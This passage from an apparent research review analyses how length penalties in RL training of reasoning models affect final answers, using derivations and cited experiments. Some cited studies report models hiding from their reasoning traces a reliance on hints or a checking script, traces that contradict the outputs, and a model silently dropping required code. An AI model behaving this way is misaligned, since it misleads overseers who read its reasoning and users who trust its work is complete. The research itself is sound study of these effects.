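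$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid z)\big].$$

Suppose the reward is $c-\lambda|z|$, which penalizes only the trace and does so whether or not the answer is right. The penalty's contribution to the answer term is

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[|z|\sum_y\pi(y\mid z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid z)\Big]=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[|z|\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid z)\Big]=0,$$

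because the probabilities of all possible answers to a given trace add up to 1 whatever the weights are. After a long trace, the penalty discourages every possible answer in proportion to how often the model writes it. No answer gains on any other.

Once the problem and the weights are fixed, only the trace can link its own length to the answer's. If short traces tend to come with short answers, that correlation therefore comes from conditioning the answer on the trace. Rewarding the whole rollout for a short trace doesn't separately favor short answers, because the shared advantage adds only noise to the answer's tokens. In a single update, an answer that happened to follow a short trace does become more likely, but other samples cancel this on average.

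A correct-only penalty gives a different result. Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the model answers correctly after trace $z$. With the reward $c(1-\lambda|z|)$, the answer term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(1-\lambda|z|)\,\nabla p(z)\big],$$

where the gradient holds the trace fixed. Training still pushes toward correct answers, but less strongly after long traces. At 0.0001 per token, the push has a weight of 0.9 after a trace of 1,000 tokens and 0.6 after one of 4,000. Nothing in the expression favors a short answer. The answer's length changes only if correct answers to a given trace tend to be longer or shorter than wrong ones.

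If the penalty counts the whole output, the reward is $c-\lambda(|z|+|y|)$. With $m(z)$ as the average length of the answers that follow trace $z$, the answer term is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla p(z)-\lambda\,\nabla m(z)\big].$$

The second part pushes steadily toward shorter answers, at the same price per token as for the trace.

That push may be hard to notice at first. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trace typically accounts for more than 90% of the tokens. If trace lengths in a group have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, and answer lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 50, the answers account for 0.25% of the variance in total length. Which rollouts score well on length therefore depends almost entirely on the trace.

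### What group normalization changes

The derivation assumes an exact gradient, with fresh rollouts for every update, no clipping, and no division by the group's standard deviation or by the rollout's length. Some training setups come close to these conditions. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) subtracts only the group's mean reward "to obtain an unbiased gradient". Including a rollout's own reward in that mean shrinks the expected update slightly but doesn't change its direction.

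GRPO's division by the standard deviation does more, because the standard deviation depends on whether the rollout's own answer is correct. Let $A(1)$ be the advantage that a rollout would get if its answer were right and $A(0)$ the advantage if it were wrong, with its trace and all the other rollouts unchanged. For any penalty that depends on traces and correctness alone, the expected push on the answer's tokens is

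$$\big[A(1)-A(0)\big]\,\nabla p(z).$$

Suppose each rollout in a group of four receives a penalty of 0.0001 per token, applied only to its reasoning trace. Three of the rollouts are correct, with traces of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The table shows what happens to the fourth.

| Fourth rollout's trace | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Difference | Difference without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
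| 1,000 tokens | +0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.0 | −1.7 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 tokens | −1.3 | −1.7 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The penalty affects the push toward a correct answer only when the division is applied. The push is then more than six times as strong after the shortest trace as after the longest. A penalty on every rollout therefore resembles a penalty on correct rollouts only, at least in groups that are mostly correct. *Know When to Stop* (2026) recommends normalizing correct and incorrect rollouts separately to keep length from distorting advantages.

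GRPO's division by length introduces a preference for short answers that the formula itself does not contain, because the length includes the answer. After a 3,000-token trace with a positive advantage, each token in a rollout with a 300-token answer gets a 9% larger push than each token in one with a 600-token answer. When the advantage is negative, the same factor favors the longer answer. Short traces tend to have positive advantages under a penalty, so this factor slightly favors short answers after short traces. Averaging over all the tokens in a group instead of within each rollout largely removes the effect.

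When the penalty covers the whole output, normalization can greatly amplify the direct pressure on the answer. In a group where every response is correct, normalization penalizes an extra token more heavily when the response lengths vary less. If training makes the traces more uniform in length, the pressure on answers therefore rises even though the developer has not changed the penalty coefficient.

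### Shared weights

A trace-only penalty still changes the weights through the trace term, and the model uses those weights to write its answer. For a small update of size $\eta$, the average length of the answer to a fixed trace changes by approximately

$$-\eta\lambda\,\big\langle\nabla m(z),\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}|z|\big\rangle.$$

The inner product in angle brackets measures how far the two gradients point the same way. It is positive if the weight changes that shorten traces also shorten answers. If the gradients are orthogonal, it is zero and answers stay the same length. The algebra does not show which case holds.

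The nearest evidence comes from hybrid models, which can either write a reasoning trace before answering or skip it. In their no-think mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block, so everything the model writes is part of the final answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in this mode on math problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and the number of phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. When Zhu and colleagues tripled the weight change from training, 51% of responses contained a tag closing a reasoning block that the model had never opened. Resetting a small part of the trained model's activations that distinguishes the two modes removed 75% of the accuracy gain, so the model had largely learned to reason in its answers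 the way it already reasoned in its traces.

Shared weights can carry habits from one kind of text to another. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) supports this by showing that no-think outputs became shorter and contained less reasoning when the thinking and no-think modes had separate feed-forward weights.

But in those experiments, the habits moved into the text that was being trained. A length penalty on the trace raises the opposite question of whether text that no reward applies to also changes. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) provides relevant evidence from Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO in no-think mode. At two checkpoints, the model's average activations in that mode had moved by 53% and 66% of the original gap between the modes, compared with 6% and 10% in think mode, which was not trained. Across the paper's checkpoints, the shift was strong along the direction associated with deliberation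 (a standardized effect of 3.15) and almost absent along the one associated with the clean solution written after it (0.02).

Both results suggest that weight sharing has a limited effect on the final answer. However, they concern activations, and the training made outputs longer, whereas a length penalty is meant to shorten them. A reasoning trace and its answer are also more closely connected than two modes with different prompts, so a length penalty on the trace could affect the answer more than these results suggest.

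### Answers written from shorter traces

A penalty on reasoning can affect the final answer through conditioning, without changing the weights that write the answer. A few early tokens can change the rest of the output. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) started a reasoning model's trace with about three tokens from another model's direct answer to a factual question, and the median response fell from 1,128 tokens to 477.

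Shortening a model's reasoning can make its final answer longer. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that lets users cap the number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the cap, the software closes the reasoning block and the model has to answer. An early version wrote longer final answers to make up for the missing reasoning, and at tight caps it often continued as if the block were still open. NVIDIA then added training examples with traces cut off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and answers left intact, and the model stopped compensating in this way. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports cutting 3% of the training traces in the same way.

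Xu and colleagues trained their models to answer from cut-off traces. As they tightened the reasoning budget, the answers became slightly longer on AIME 2024 and stayed about the same length on a coding benchmark. In all these cases the software cut the trace in the middle, leaving the reasoning unfinished. A model that has learned to keep its traces short may end them at a natural stopping point, so the answer would not have to complete the reasoning.

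When a model writes no reasoning trace, much of the reasoning moves into the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem in no-think mode, compared with 11,394 in think mode, and that its supposed summary included reconsideration partway through. Training can increase this further. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a reward for correctness lengthened the 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens.

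A trace-only penalty gives the model a reason to move its reasoning into the answer. In the trace term, each trace counts for $p(z)-\lambda|z|$, which is its chance of leading to a correct answer minus a penalty for its length. A trace that stops early and leaves the working to the answer can keep $p(z)$ high while incurring only a small penalty. At 0.0001 per token, a 3,000-token trace with a 300-token answer loses 0.30 of its reward, while a 500-token trace with a 2,800-token answer loses 0.05, even though both total 3,300 tokens and the user waits just as long. A whole-output penalty would subtract 0.33 in each case, which removes the incentive to move reasoning into the answer but directly pushes the model to shorten the explanation that the user wanted.

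Developers can set separate length penalties for the reasoning trace and the final answer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on open-ended tasks with a reward model that tended to favor long responses, and the answers grew longer without more substantive reasoning. They added one penalty on the answer's length and another on the answer's length minus the trace's. The second penalty starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the trace and reaches its maximum when the difference is 2,048. They designed it to encourage reasoning, but it would also discourage a model from moving its reasoning into the answer.

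### When the penalty falls on the output

Drori and colleagues (2025) studied spillover in the opposite direction, from a penalty on the output to the content of the trace. Their three kinds of task were solving a puzzle in a computer terminal where the model could read the solution from the checking script, factoring the derivative of a polynomial, and answering questions that came with a hint. In each, they penalized the output for showing something the model relied on, such as the script or the hint. They never scored the trace, yet the traces also came to show it less, even though the model kept using it.

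There are two proposed causes for a penalty on a model's outputs also affecting its reasoning. Parametric spillover occurs because the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its outputs may leave it out of everything it writes. Conditional spillover occurs because the output depends on the reasoning written before it. Traces that avoid the subject make acceptable outputs more likely, so they earn more reward and training reinforces them.

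Conditional spillover shows up in the gradient. If $h(y)$ is a penalty on the output and $H(z)$ is its average over the outputs that follow trace $z$, the penalty contributes

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z)\big]$$

to the trace term. This does not average to zero unless every trace leads to the same expected penalty. The trace comes first and can influence what the output costs, whereas an answer cannot change the length of a trace that is already complete. A penalty on outputs therefore trains the trace, while a penalty on the trace puts no such pressure on the answer. Conditioning still alters the answer, but only as a side effect of its changed input.

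Drori and colleagues tried two remedies that differ in the same way. One uses separate models for the trace and the output, which removes parametric spillover and would also remove it for a trace penalty. The other, reward targeting, deletes the term above, so that traces no longer get credit for leading to acceptable outputs. Its counterpart for a trace penalty would not apply the penalty to the answer's tokens, where it has no effect on average anyway under an unnormalized gradient. Together, the remedies preserved most of what the traces had shown without a loss of reward in two of the tasks, but in the task with hints, the reward fell almost to zero.

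These experiments examined content rather than length. A phrase can disappear from both the reasoning and the final answer without making either noticeably shorter. The experiments therefore show that a penalty on reasoning has routes to the final answer, but not that shorter traces produce shorter answers.

Training can also change a model's output without changing its reasoning trace to match. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) asked three models to stay within a word limit but rewarded outputs that exceeded it. By the end of training, every output was over the limit, some by a factor of three, yet the traces still mostly discussed how to stay within it. The trace and output shared weights, and every token received the same unnormalized advantage, so neither of these conditions forces the trace to follow the output.

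### Telling the routes apart

Each route predicts a different result when an experimenter changes one part of the training or swaps one part of the output.

| Route | Test | Result if the route matters |
|---|---|---|
| Counted answer tokens | Train with the same penalty on the whole output and on the trace alone | Answers shorten more when the penalty counts them |
| Shared advantage | With a trace-only penalty, apply the penalty to all tokens or to trace tokens only | Accuracy after a given trace differs under a correct-only penalty or GRPO; otherwise the runs differ only by noise |
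| Shared weights | Train on trace tokens only, then have the trained and original models answer from identical traces | The trained model's answers differ in length |
| Conditioning | Have the original model answer from its own traces and from the trained model's | Answers differ although the same model wrote them |

If answers get shorter even when the penalty applies only to trace tokens, the cause must be shared weights or conditioning, and the last two tests can distinguish between them. Each comparison also needs a run with no length penalty, because training for correctness alone can change answers.

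Xu and colleagues used swaps like these to study accuracy. On AIME 2024, with budgets of 500 tokens for the trace and 1,000 for the solution, the original model scored 2.1%. Replacing only its traces with those of the trained model raised the score to 3.5%, and replacing only its solutions raised it to 10.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the trained model wrote solutions. This is expected, since the training rewarded correct solutions from cut-off traces, and it is not evidence of spillover. The missing comparison is the length of the solutions in the same four combinations of traces and solutions.

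Existing experiments rarely isolate one route from the penalty to the final answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalizes only the part of the trace that follows the first correct answer, but before reinforcement learning, the model also trained on examples rewritten to leave out additional summaries, so short answers could come from those examples. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Feron and a co-author (2026) do not divide by the standard deviation and use a leave-one-out average, as in the derivation above. But their penalty counts trace and answer together, so the changes they found in final answers may reflect direct pressure on the answer as much as spillover from the trace.

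## Changes in final answers, shortcuts and refusals

The most direct evidence on what users receive comes from a 2026 study by Luc Feron and a co-author. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,400 math problems and tested it on code, spelling, harmful requests and ordinary chats. Their main finding was that the trained model's traces more often mentioned relying on a hint. They also looked for laziness and for changes in the answers themselves.

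They used Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty with eight rollouts per group, and counted the tokens of both the trace and the final answer. With the coefficient at 0.4, a correct rollout one standard deviation longer than the average correct one loses 0.29 of its reward, and one a standard deviation shorter loses 0.11. At the strongest compression they achieved, outputs were about 15% of their original length, and they had trouble shortening them further without damaging the model's abilities.

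Some comparisons set the penalized model against one given the same kind of training without the penalty, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of reinforcement learning on math. The spelling test compared the penalized model only with the original model, so it cannot separate the two effects.

| Test | Penalized model | Baseline | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Coefficient 0.4 | Training without a penalty | One attempt per problem at each checkpoint |
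| Code refactoring | 100 steps at 0.4, then 60 at 0.6 | Original model, and 100 steps without a penalty | 50 attempts per task |
| Spelling | 100 steps at 0.4 | Original model | 100 attempts |
| Refusals | Coefficient 0.4, three models | Coefficient 0 | 2,500 prompts |
| Chats | 100 steps at 0.4 | 100 steps without a penalty | 100 prompts |

The AIME test checked whether training had harmed the model's mathematical ability, and accuracy held up. But the test had only 30 problems, with one attempt at each. At an accuracy near 65%, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. Scores from several checkpoints reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but a loss of a few points could still have gone unnoticed.

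### Code that the model left out

Feron and a co-author gave the refactoring test to their most compressed model. The model received the code of a class, which is a bundle of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used the old method to use the new function, and return the complete working code.

The model's success rate fell sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the standalone function correctly and began copying out the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been, leaving out everything after that point.

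In both tasks, none of the missing methods used the extracted method, so the model would only have had to copy them unchanged. When Feron and a co-author reordered the methods so that at least one of the later ones needed an edit, performance recovered fully. The model could therefore still write out the whole class, and it stopped early only when the remaining methods needed no changes.

Feron and a co-author regard this as a mild form of laziness, since the model made every change that required thought. That reading is generous, because the prompt asked for the full code, and a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose working methods. A language model that read the traces also could not predict that the answer would be incomplete.

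Judging by the baseline trained without a penalty, the penalty probably caused the omissions, although the baseline had 100 training steps and the compressed model had 160. It is less clear how a penalty applied during training on math came to affect code. Final answers to math problems are short, so they contributed little to the length differences that training rewarded. A refactoring answer consists mostly of copied text, and the model seems to have applied a general preference for brevity to it.

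### Checking by paragraph

In the spelling test, a shortcut in the reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original Qwen3-4B recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with the length penalty, accuracy fell to 84%.

In half of the wrong attempts, the penalized model read the text paragraph by paragraph instead of checking every word, and concluded that there were no errors. That is about eight of the 16 wrong attempts in 100, enough to account for most of the ten-point drop. The model chose this approach at the start of its trace, so the penalty had influenced its plan as well as the wording of individual steps. When prompted to go step by step, it returned to checking every word.

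The drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, which would happen by chance roughly one time in 50. But the test used one text with one misspelling, and Feron and a co-author chose the task because they expected shortcuts on it. Because the baseline was the original model, some of the change could come from training on math problems rather than from the length penalty. The failed attempts are stronger evidence than the percentages because they show the model using a shorter method that misses the error.

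### Refusals

A refusal can be a single sentence or can explain the problem and suggest an alternative. Feron and a co-author gave 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception to three models: Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 7-billion-parameter checkpoints that Arora and Zanette trained. A language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals that gave reasons, and hard refusals that were terse and strict.

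They expected the penalty to favor the two shortest kinds of response, hard refusals and full compliance. Hard refusals did become more common in all three models, by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B (3.5 standard deviations), 8 in the 7-billion-parameter model (7.1 standard deviations) and 3 in Nemotron (2.4 standard deviations). Soft refusals became rarer, while the two kinds of compliance changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. So the models were about as willing to help with fraud as before, but they explained their refusals less often.

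The standard deviations reflect the number of prompts but not the variation between training runs, so a second run with the same settings might have produced a different shift. But the shift went in the same direction in three models, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying change in models trained with Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 method to follow a length target in the prompt. One benchmark, HarmBench, consists of 400 harmful requests, and an automatic judge labels each response safe or unsafe. Another, FaithEval, gives the model a passage and a question that the passage cannot answer, and the model should say that it can't be answered from the passage.

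| Model | HarmBench, safe responses: original | L1-Exact | L1-Max | FaithEval, admits no answer: original | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 21.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 30.5% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 58.8% | 58.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% |

Qwen3-8B gave safe responses about ten percentage points less often after L1 training. It also completed 61.7% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark where models use tools over several steps, after training with L1-Exact, up from 55.5% before. The automatic judge for HarmBench is reasonably reliable, since it agreed with human annotators on 463 of 513 sampled decisions.

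The amount of shortening does not predict the size of the damage. On FaithEval, L1-Exact cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs by 65%, and the model invented answers far more often. It cut Qwen3-8B's outputs by 29%, and that model improved slightly. On HarmBench, Qwen3-8B's outputs became only 19% shorter. An instruction to be concise, without any training, lowered the share of safe responses to 63.0% even though the outputs grew by 29%.

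Zeng, Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Training may overwrite what the model learned about safety, or a shorter trace may leave less room to consider possible harm. Their baseline is the model before L1 training, and earlier researchers had found that even harmless additional training can weaken refusals, so the result does not isolate the effect of the length term. It still shows that developers should test safety again after training for brevity. Feron and a co-author did isolate the length term and found little change in compliance, though they used a different penalty, mostly smaller models and other prompts.

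### Ordinary conversations

To test everyday use, Feron and a co-author took 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model compared the answers of the penalized and unpenalized versions of Qwen3-4B without seeing the traces. It checked for confident false claims, confused or contradictory passages, a hostile or crude tone, and too little or too much information. The two versions were much the same on all of these.

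This is reassuring only about large effects. If 20% of answers in each version had a given fault, the difference between the two rates would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, so a rise of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The test also used the model trained for 100 steps at 0.4, which was less compressed than the one that left out methods. The judge rated the answers' quality, not their length, so somewhat shorter answers of similar quality would have counted as unchanged.

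### Written solutions and missing traces

On easy math problems, a penalty can remove the explanation written for the user. Ling and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which two friends need $200 for a baseball camp, have earned $83 and $91, and must find how much more they need. The original model used 265 tokens. It added and subtracted in its trace, then repeated both steps as a numbered solution and ended with $26 in a box. After training, the model used 54 tokens, with one sentence for the addition, one for the subtraction, and a box containing 26.

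The separate solution is gone, but a reader can still follow the two sentences that remain, so the loss is small on this problem. A student who needs help with a harder problem might want the headings and the explanation of each step.

The reward makes the model likely to drop explanations from its final answers. It depends only on whether the final result matches the known answer and on the length of the whole output, so a clear explanation does not raise it. With $\alpha=4$ and $\gamma=0.5$, cutting the output from 265 to 54 tokens raises the reward from 1.25 to 1.54. The length bonus falls more slowly as outputs get longer, so adding a 100-token explanation lowers the reward by 0.066 after a 165-token trace but by only 0.0003 after a 7,000-token one.

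Ling and colleagues also report a surprising change in how often the model put tags around its reasoning. Before training, every output on the three benchmarks had these tags. Afterward, they remained in 26 of 1,319 outputs on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on MATH-500, and all 30 on AIME 2024. The researchers conclude that the model can tell when a question is easy enough to answer without thinking first.

The count of tags does not quite support that. The two sentences in the car-wash example are reasoning, regardless of where the tags are. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) similarly notes that models with their reasoning channel switched off can still work through a problem in the visible answer, and that even a short response may contain a step of inference. Missing tags show that the model no longer separates its working from its answer. Unlike DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero, this reward had no term for keeping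 the tags, so the model could drop them to save tokens without losing reward.

The length bonus may not be the only cause. Ling and colleagues' training also cut off every rollout at 2,000 tokens, and they compared the trained model only with the original one, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), traces nearly vanished in a task where the model chose an answer after reading several candidate solutions. The model often repeated the placeholder text from the instructions instead of reasoning. The paper attributes this to the candidates, which left the model little to work out for itself. A version trained to answer directly did only slightly worse. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a trace that contributes little. The same may have happened with GSM8K, whose problems are easy for a 7-billion-parameter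 model.

### Treating the trace and the answer separately

A developer who wants shorter reasoning but complete answers can limit the two separately. Elastic Reasoning, by Xu and colleagues, sets one token budget for the reasoning trace and another for the solution. If the trace reaches its limit, the software closes it and the model starts on the solution with the full solution budget. A single limit on the whole output would often cut off the solution, because it comes last.

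They also trained models under these conditions, with 1,000 tokens for each part and a reward for solving the task. The swap of traces and solutions mentioned earlier used four trace budgets, each with 1,000 tokens for the solution. The table gives the accuracy of the original and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024.

| Trace written by | Solution written by | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
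|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained | Original | 3.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| Original | Trained | 10.8% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained | Trained | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

At the tightest budget, most of the gain comes from better solutions. At 2,000 tokens, better solutions and better traces help almost equally, raising accuracy by 9.4 and 8.1 percentage points. When the reasoning stops very early, accuracy depends mostly on whether the model has learned to complete the work in its solution, but with a larger budget it also depends on what the model writes in the trace.

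The training was essential for code. The original 14-billion-parameter coding model solved less than 10% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with budgets below 4,000 tokens, even when space was reserved for the solution. The trained version solved 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the solution. It also wrote 37.4% fewer tokens when there was no token limit, so the cut-offs during training had made it briefer in general.

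*The Coupling Tax* (2026) also found that reserving space for the answer was not enough. A model limited to 512 tokens in total scored 56.0%, whether or not the last 256 were reserved for its answer. Feeding the 256-token trace to the same model in its non-thinking mode raised accuracy to 67.6%. Answering directly in 256 tokens, with no trace, gave 87.0%, so a trace that short lowered accuracy even when the answer had enough room.

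Xu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their approach. Some tasks mix reasoning and answering, so there may be no clear point at which to separate them. In education, law or health care, cutting the reasoning short could also remove a justification that the user needs.

The training update can also separate the reasoning trace from the final answer. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), the model writes several summaries from the same partial trace, and GRPO compares those summaries only with one another. Because they share a trace, its length cannot give one summary an advantage over another. A length penalty on the trace therefore no longer affects the answer through a shared advantage, though it could still do so through the model's weights, which usually produce both parts.

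Other developers target the visible text directly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks when a correct response contains words such as "wait" or "hmm", which tend to mark reasoning. The penalty has three levels, depending on how many of these words appear, and does not apply to thinking-mode responses on math and reasoning tasks. The reward would not penalize a long explanation that avoids those words.

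The method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* deliberately shortens the answer by training on examples without the usual summary. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate these examples shortened its outputs by about 10% across seven benchmarks, from 8,295 tokens to 7,475, with no loss of accuracy. The paper concludes that the summary does not contribute to performance, because the model has already found the answer before it starts summarizing.

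That is true of performance as the benchmarks define it, but a program that checks the result cannot detect that an explanation is missing. The ethics statement acknowledges that removing the summary might make the outputs harder to read. The paper's token counts also cover the whole output, so shorter reasoning traces may account for part of the 820-token saving.

### Measurements of answer length

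Answer shortening is much less well measured than trace shortening. Researchers who train with a length penalty usually report the length of the whole output, which is mostly the trace, so a large cut to the explanation the user receives barely changes the reported figure. For example, if a trace shrinks from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 and the answer from 300 to 100, the total falls by 51%, compared with 47% if the answer had stayed the same length.

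Zeng, Huang and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks, once with a length penalty and once without, and tracked the lengths of traces and answers separately. Answers grew quickly without the penalty, while traces stayed about the same length. With the penalty, traces and answers grew together, and the answers ended up shorter than in the other run.

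Their penalty targeted the answers, however. It discouraged answers much longer than their traces, and it subtracted 0.00025 for every token in an answer longer than 1,024 tokens, up to a maximum of 1 for answers beyond 4,096 tokens. Crossing the first threshold therefore added 0.26 to the penalty at once, before weighting. The experiment shows that penalizing answers directly can keep them short, but it did not test penalizing only the trace. It also compared only lengths, not the quality of the answers.

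*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) counted the words in Qwen3 models' answers to tasks with precise instructions, excluding the thinking blocks. With thinking switched on, the average answer was 11 to 67 words longer than with it off, depending on the model. The median rose clearly only in the smallest model, by 16 words, and barely changed or fell slightly in the larger ones. This suggests that a shorter trace need not bring a shorter answer, since even removing the trace left the typical answer at much the same length. But the models already had both modes, and a length penalty might change how they write in either.

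The same comparison indicates that modest changes in answer length can matter. On instructions that the paper classes as requiring precision, thinking lowered the pass rate by 8.5 percentage points, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points among pairs of answers with similar word counts. Matching excludes the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it cannot prove that length caused the failures. It is still a simple way to check whether answers changed in more than length, and researchers could use it to compare models trained with and without a penalty.

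## Accuracy at different lengths on math benchmarks

The calculations above assumed a relationship between length and accuracy. Nohara and colleagues measured it by training the same starting model many times with different penalties and coefficients, then comparing the resulting models' output length and accuracy.

### One model trained to many lengths

The experiments started from three models: a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained. On the distilled model, they varied the strength of Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP, and DRPO, which gives short correct answers more weight in the update instead of changing the reward. On the two Qwen3 models, they varied only ALP. They also included training each model without a penalty. All runs from the same starting model used the same problems, number of steps, and limit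 of about 16,000 tokens per rollout.

With all three methods, the most accurate version of the distilled model had an intermediate output length on all four math benchmarks. This accuracy peak was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version trained with ALP scored 24.7% with outputs of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalized version scored 19.5% with outputs of more than 12,000.

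Qwen3-1.7B gained less from the penalty. The accuracy of its ALP versions peaked at an intermediate length on three benchmarks, but the unpenalized version matched or slightly beat the best ALP versions. For this model, a well-chosen penalty saved tokens but did not improve accuracy.

Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations on the distilled model. Strongly penalized versions see fewer tokens during training, which might leave them undertrained. But they still did worse when every version trained for 576 GPU-hours, which gave the strongly penalized ones more training steps than the others. Long outputs might also have scored badly because the evaluation cut them off at 32,000 tokens, but doubling the limit to 64,000 left the curve much the same.

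In the second check, raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens hardly changed the share of cut-off outputs, so most outputs that passed the first limit also passed the second. An output that never ends counts as wrong under any limit. Some of the decline in accuracy at long lengths could therefore come from the model failing to stop, rather than from worse reasoning in the outputs it finishes.

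AIME 2025 was an exception to the pattern for both Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that this exam is harder, so the peak may lie beyond the lengths they trained for. The Qwen3-4B-Base scores offer little support for that, since at its longest outputs the model did about as well on the 2025 exam (21.5%) as on the 2024 one (19.5%). The exam's 30 problems may also be too few to locate a peak.

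### How precise an AIME score is

Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and researchers sample $k$ outputs for each of the 30 problems. The standard error of the score from sampling alone is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\sqrt{30k}}.$$

The upper limit on the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for one output per problem, 2.9 for 10 and 1.1 for 64. Actual errors are smaller, because a model solves many problems almost always or almost never. When *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) repeated evaluations of fixed models with 32 outputs per problem, AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, compared with the formula's limit of 1.6.

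Nohara and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per problem, so for scores near 20%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of at most 1.3 points. The 5.2-point gap for Qwen3-4B-Base is about four times that, so chance variation in the sampled outputs does not explain it.

Two other sources of random error remain. One is the choice of problems, since 5.2 points on AIME is about one and a half problems. If the accuracies on individual problems have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average over 30 problems estimates accuracy on exams of this kind with a standard error of 6.4 points. Testing two models on the same exam cancels only part of this error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that error bars are too narrow when they reflect only repeated runs on fixed questions.

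The other is the training run itself. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds end with different models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between such runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each setting, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma$ at 5 points, that means 16 runs for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The spread depends heavily on the setup, though. *Consensus as Privileged Context* found only 0.3 points across three runs of its own method, and with a spread of 1 point, four runs would be enough to detect a difference of 2.

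Each point on the curves of Nohara and colleagues represents a single trained model, so a single comparison is not enough to establish where accuracy peaks. The evidence is stronger because the distilled model showed a peak with three different methods and on four math and two programming benchmarks. Scores can be unstable even on larger tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that MATH-500 and AMC scores remained volatile when averaged over five evaluations, and that the same model scored differently on different computer clusters.

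### Single answers and majority votes

To find out why longer outputs could be less accurate, Nohara and colleagues looked at how a model's answers to the same problem agree with one another. They sampled $N$ outputs for each problem and grouped them by final answer. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of outputs that give some other answer:

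$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\big),$$

where $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of outputs in the largest group for problem $q$.

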